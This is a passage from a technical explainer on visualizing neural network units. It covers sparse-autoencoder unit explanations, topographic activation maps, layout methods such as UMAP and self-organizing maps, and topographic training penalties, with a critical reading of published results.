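where $w_k$ is the unit's column in $W_{\text{dec}}$. Another network turns the changed tokens back into a picture, which shows what became stronger or weaker.

Gu and colleagues tested whether these pictures help explain 1,000 units. They gave a language model examples for a unit and asked it to choose which of two new photographs would activate the unit more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the language model's accuracy for autoencoders trained on DINOv3 features.

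| Evidence for each unit | Bird photographs (NABirds) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| top images with their maps | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| the same, plus changed pictures | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| top images with maps, plus images with low activation | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| all three | 74.8% | 76.2% |

The changed pictures helped with birds but lowered accuracy on ImageNet. Adding ordinary photographs with low activation helped on both datasets, and helped more on birds than the changed pictures did. Finding these photographs takes only a search through the activations that the maps already use, with no extra network.

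## Layouts that place similar units side by side

The units of fc6 have no natural order, so a plot can arrange them in any order that makes it easier to read. A topographic layout puts units with similar responses or weights near each other, so that active units form patches instead of scattered dots. A unit's position in the plot does not correspond to a location in the image, so a bright patch at the upper left can come from an object anywhere in the image.

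Researchers can compute the layout after training without changing the network, or build it into training, which changes the weights the network learns.

### Layouts computed after training

Neuroscientists often draw recordings from scalp electrodes as a coloured map of the head seen from above. Each electrode has a known location, and a program interpolates the colours between electrodes. *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps* (Krug, Ratul and colleagues, 2022) adapts this kind of map to network layers, whose units have no location until a program assigns one. Its first test case is a small network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with one hidden fully connected layer of 128 units.

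The program averages each unit's activation over the images of each digit. It then subtracts the unit's average over all ten digits, which leaves a profile of ten numbers per unit. The table shows the calculation for three made-up units and only three digits.

| | Digit 0 | Digit 1 | Digit 2 | Average | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2, −2, 0 |
| Unit B | 12 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 2, −2, 0 |
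| Unit C | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | −2, 2, 0 |

Units A and B have the same profile, so they belong side by side and always have the same colour, although B is much more active. Unit C has the opposite profile, so it belongs elsewhere. A zero in a profile means that the unit responds to that digit as it does to digits on average, not that it is inactive.

The program then places the 128 units in the plane according to their profiles, spreads them out evenly and scales both coordinates to run from 0 to 1. To draw the map for one digit, it colours each unit red if its profile value for that digit is positive, blue if it is negative and white if it is zero. It then fills the space between the units by linear interpolation to produce an image of 100 × 100 pixels. The positions and the colour scale stay the same for all ten digits, so a viewer can compare the maps directly.

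### Eleven layout methods compared

Krug and colleagues tested six basic ways to place the units.

| Method | How it places the units |
|---|---|
| PCA | uses two weighted sums of the profile values as coordinates, chosen to keep as much of the variation as possible |
| t-SNE | tries to keep each unit near the units with the most similar profiles |
| UMAP | has the same aim as t-SNE but builds a network of neighbours first |
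| Self-organizing map | fits a grid of nodes to the profiles and assigns each unit to a node |
| Graph | links the 7.5% most similar pairs and draws linked units close together |
| Particle swarm | moves the units in small steps, with one force that groups similar units and another that evens out the spacing |

The self-organizing map, which Teuvo Kohonen introduced in the 1980s, is the oldest of these methods that was designed to produce a map. Each node of its grid has its own list of numbers. For every profile, the program finds the node with the closest list, then shifts the lists of that node and its neighbours on the grid slightly towards the profile. The program shrinks the neighbourhood as it repeats this step, and nearby nodes end up with similar lists. This test used a grid of 12 × 12 nodes for 128 units.

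The other five of the 11 methods were hybrids. Each started from one of the first five layouts in the table and then applied only the particle swarm's spacing force.

The researchers first compared the 11 maps for the digit 0 by eye. They wanted round maps without gaps, like maps of the head, with continuous regions of similar activity. All the methods formed such regions, but the self-organizing map split some groups of similar units into several places, because nothing in it penalizes putting similar units far apart. The six methods that used the particle swarm spaced the units most evenly, so only they went on to the next test, along with a baseline that spread the units evenly from random positions.

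For that test, the researchers computed each layout 100 times from the same profiles and measured the pictures in two ways. They blurred each picture, or shrank and enlarged it, and calculated the mean squared difference from the original, which is small if neighbouring colours are alike. They also counted the red and blue regions and measured their average size. They considered a few large regions good, although a map with a single region would be uninformative.

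On the fully connected layer, UMAP and t-SNE did best when each was followed by even spacing. The t-SNE version had slightly smaller squared differences, though not significantly so, while the UMAP version was clearly better on the counts and sizes of regions. The particle swarm on its own did about as badly as the random baseline. On a convolutional layer with 128 channels, the UMAP version ranked first on every measure, so Krug and colleagues chose it.

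Smooth maps with large patches score higher on these measures. None of them includes how many of the units most similar to a given unit are placed next to it, so the highest-scoring method produces the tidiest maps of those compared, but not necessarily the most accurate.

### What the picture can wrongly suggest

Viewers tend to judge how many units a patch contains by its area, which is misleading when the units are unevenly spaced. In the plain t-SNE layout of the digit network, interpolation spread the colour of some strongly active units across the gaps beside them. The resulting red region was so large that these units wrongly appeared to be in the majority.

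Even spacing corrects this, because a region that covers a quarter of the map then holds about a quarter of the units. But it also closes the gaps between dissimilar groups, so the border between two of them can look the same as a border between groups that differ only slightly.

Interpolation also adds colours that don't correspond to any unit, as it does when a program enlarges an activation map. Where a strongly red unit lies next to a strongly blue one, the program draws a white band between them, as if there were units there with a neutral response.

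The larger problem is that two dimensions are too few. Three units that are all equally different from one another can sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, but a fourth cannot be placed in the plane at that same distance from all three. With 128 profiles of ten numbers each, every layout must misrepresent some similarities. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that UMAP plots of features from a language model can place similar features far apart and group dissimilar ones into a false cluster. In one of its examples, two features for "music album" were each other's nearest neighbours in the original space, but UMAP distorted how close they were.

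To check the UMAP layout, Yan and colleagues draw a second diagram from the original distances. They cover the features with overlapping balls of a fixed radius, draw each ball as a dot, and link two dots if their balls share a feature. A patch in the UMAP plot is more believable if its members also share balls or belong to linked ones. Because the second diagram does not have one dot per unit, it is better for checking a layout than for displaying activations.

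A layout also depends on the groups that the researcher chose. Profiles based on ten digits cannot separate two units that differ only in how they respond to thick and thin strokes. Directions on the map have no meaning, because rotating the whole layout keeps all the distances the same. Researchers therefore have to use the same layout to compare two states of a network. Krug and colleagues followed a digit network through 1,875 training steps, using positions computed from the final network throughout. The first shapes appeared after about 20 steps, and little changed after about 500.

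### Finding wrong labels and unused units

In another test, Krug and colleagues used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and relabelled 90% of the test images of T-shirts as trousers. They drew separate maps for the images that the network classified correctly and those that it seemed to get wrong. The map for the seemingly misclassified "trousers" looked much like the map for correctly classified T-shirts, which suggested that the labels were false. This was an easy case because they knew what they had changed. A numerical comparison of the activations, like the distance between fc7 lists in an earlier section, could find the same resemblance without a layout.

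The maps also had a region at the upper left that was white for every group. Its units responded the same way to all the kinds of clothing, perhaps because some of them were never active. In a plot of the plain list, these units would be scattered, and a viewer would have to follow each one through all the plots to notice them. Here the layout saves that work, and because the units are evenly spaced, the size of the region shows roughly how many are involved.

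### Layouts built into training

To build in a layout, researchers give each unit a fixed place on a grid before training and add a penalty for differences between neighbours. A simple version is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal E}\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual classification error, $w_i$ is the list of incoming weights of unit $i$, $\mathcal E$ is the set of neighbouring pairs and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

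Suppose three units in a row have one incoming weight each, with the values 1, 5 and 2. The squared differences between neighbours add up to (1 − 5)² + (5 − 2)² = 25. In the order 1, 2, 5, they add up to 1 + 9 = 10. Reordering the units now changes the total error, so the earlier argument that training favours no order does not apply. Flipping the whole grid, however, does not change the penalty, so two networks trained this way can end up as mirror images of each other.

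The penalty would be zero if all three weights were equal, but then the units would all respond alike and the layer would be useless. Reducing one part of the error can therefore increase the other, and a strong penalty can lower the network's accuracy.

In *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition with Learned Topographic Filter Maps*, Krug and Stober (2019) used a related penalty in a convolutional speech recognizer. They arranged layers of 256 filters in 16 × 16 grids and layers of 2,048 filters in 64 × 32 grids. Training encouraged each filter to point in a similar direction to its neighbours in a 3 × 3 area, with more weight on the closest ones. They then averaged the activations for each speech sound and plotted the averages on the grid.

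The plots were still hard to read because the values did not change smoothly across the grid, so Krug and Stober averaged them over 3 × 3 windows, which gave smooth maps. That smoothness is weak evidence of organization, since two adjacent windows share six of their nine filters and would have similar averages even if the filters were arranged at random. When they synthesized inputs for the region that responded most to a sound, they found no patterns typical of that sound. The sound /T/, for example, strongly activated many parts of the grid, so any one region captured only part of the response.

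The smoothness of the layout also depends on whether neighbouring units are trained to have similar weights or similar activations. *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs Through Weight Similarity* (Truong and Hasson, 2025) compared the two on a fully connected layer of 121 units in an 11 × 11 grid. Penalizing differences between the weights of immediate neighbours gave smooth patches of activity. Penalizing low correlation between their activations gave a pattern closer to stripes, less smooth than that of an ordinary network, because training had reduced the penalty by making some pairs of units almost perfectly correlated and leaving others weakly correlated. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy was 78% for the ordinary networks and between 74% and 77% for those with the weight penalty, depending on its strength.

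### TopoNets and larger models

Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, extended topographic training to ResNets, a vision transformer and two small language models. Their penalty compares the layer with a blurred copy of itself. If all the units have places on a sheet, their weights for one particular input form a picture $C_i$. The program shrinks this picture by a factor of three and enlarges it again to get a blurred copy $C_i'$, and the training adds

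$$\mathcal L_{\text{topo}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{C_i\cdot C_i'}{\lVert C_i\rVert\,\lVert C_i'\rVert}$$

to the usual error, multiplied by a strength $\tau$. Blurring hardly alters a smooth picture, so each fraction is close to 1 when neighbouring units have similar weights. In a ResNet, each place on the sheet belongs to a whole channel. The channel keeps its own activation map, and only its place on the sheet depends on its similarity to other channels.

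In a ResNet-18 with a medium-strength penalty ($\tau=10$), faces and bodies activated largely the same areas, while scenes activated others. Deb and colleagues report that their method reduces accuracy less than earlier ones. When they added the layout to a ResNet-18 at the same points as in an earlier topographic network, accuracy fell by 3%, compared with 6% for the earlier network. With the strongest penalty, however, it fell by 25%. A ResNet-50 with a weak penalty was about as accurate as an ordinary ResNet-18, which is a smaller network.

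Layers with smoother layouts had fewer independent patterns in their activations. Making neighbouring units alike has this effect because two units with nearly the same response carry little more information than one. A patch of 20 bright units in such a network may therefore represent far fewer than 20 separate pieces of evidence.

In a larger and more recent model, the layout had almost no effect on accuracy. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) started from a trained model with 3 billion parameters that processes images, sound and text. They placed the units of all its layers on one sheet and trained the model further, so that the correlation between two units' activations would match their nearness on the sheet. On a test that combines the three kinds of input, the model scored 43.78%,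 against 43.70% for a copy trained further without the layout. The extra training used only about 4,500 videos and the original model's outputs as targets, which helps to explain why accuracy changed so little. The result does not show that a network trained from scratch could have such a layout without losing accuracy.

### How close together the units for a class are

The units for one class can be spread across several places even when the plot is smooth. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, measured the distances between these units directly. They trained ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer, on 100 of the ImageNet classes with the squared-difference penalty given above. They call this penalty TopoLoss, but Deb and colleagues use that name for their comparison with a blurred copy, so the results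 may not hold for TopoNets.

The researchers arranged the 384 units at the end of each attention step on a 16 × 24 grid and applied the penalty to them. For each of 20 classes, they found the 16 most active units and averaged the distances between all pairs. They trained three networks at each penalty strength.

| | No penalty | α = 0.1 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.2% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
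| Average distance, in grid steps | 10.599 | 10.525 | 9.948 |
| Selectivity of single units | 0.234 | 0.235 | 0.236 |
| Patching ratio | 1.68 | 2.27 | 2.79 |

Random sets of 16 units lie 10.618 steps apart on average. Without the penalty, the units for a class are practically as scattered as a random set, as expected from the permutation argument. The strongest penalty brings them 6.1% closer together, a statistically significant but small difference. In a compact 4 × 4 block, the 16 units would be about 2.1 steps apart on average, so the penalty moves them only about 8% of the way from a random scatter to such a block. A viewer would usually not find a single bright patch for each class.

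The selectivity of single units did not change significantly, so they were no easier to match with a class than before. The selectivity formula differs from the one Morcos and colleagues used, but both range from 0 to 1 and measure selectivity for classes, not for features that several classes share.

The patching ratio measures how much the 16 units influence the output. The researchers ran an image of another class through the network, replaced these units' activations with those from an image of the chosen class, and recorded the change in the network's scores. They divided this change by the change for 16 random units. The ratio was 2.79 with the strongest penalty and 1.68 without it. Ranka and colleagues conclude that the layout concentrates the network's causal structure in local clusters.

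The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it appears. The 16 units were the most active for the class, regardless of their position on the grid. Even with the strongest penalty, they were widely scattered. The ratio was also well above 1 without any layout. A fairer test of local clusters would compare a compact block of units with an equally active set of scattered units in the same network.

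The researchers report p < 0.0001 from 60 measurements, 20 classes in each of three networks, but these measurements are not independent because classes in the same network share weights. When they compared the averages of the three networks instead, the difference was not significant (p = 0.082), though three networks are too few to rule out a real effect. In a smaller transformer, with one network per setting, the ratio was highest at α = 0.1 and fell to 1.12 at α = 1, below the 1.19 measured without the penalty.

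### Which layout helps a reader

*Topoformer* (2025), which builds spatial layouts into language models, describes spatial organization as one way the brain is easier to interpret than ordinary networks. Someone reading a plot can keep track of a few regions more easily than thousands of dots. Finding out what a region responds to still requires top images, synthesized images or ablation, as it does for a single channel.

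Ablation doesn't depend on the layout either. When AlKhamissi and colleagues suppressed the 10% of units in their model's vision part that were most selective for faces, the model almost completely lost the ability to identify faces, while other categories were largely unaffected. The researchers had found these units by measuring their responses, and the layout only showed where they were on the sheet. They note that similar ablations work in models without a layout.

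For a trained network such as AlexNet, a layout computed after training is more practical. It can group similar fc6 units into regions without reducing the network's accuracy, because it moves only the dots in the plot.
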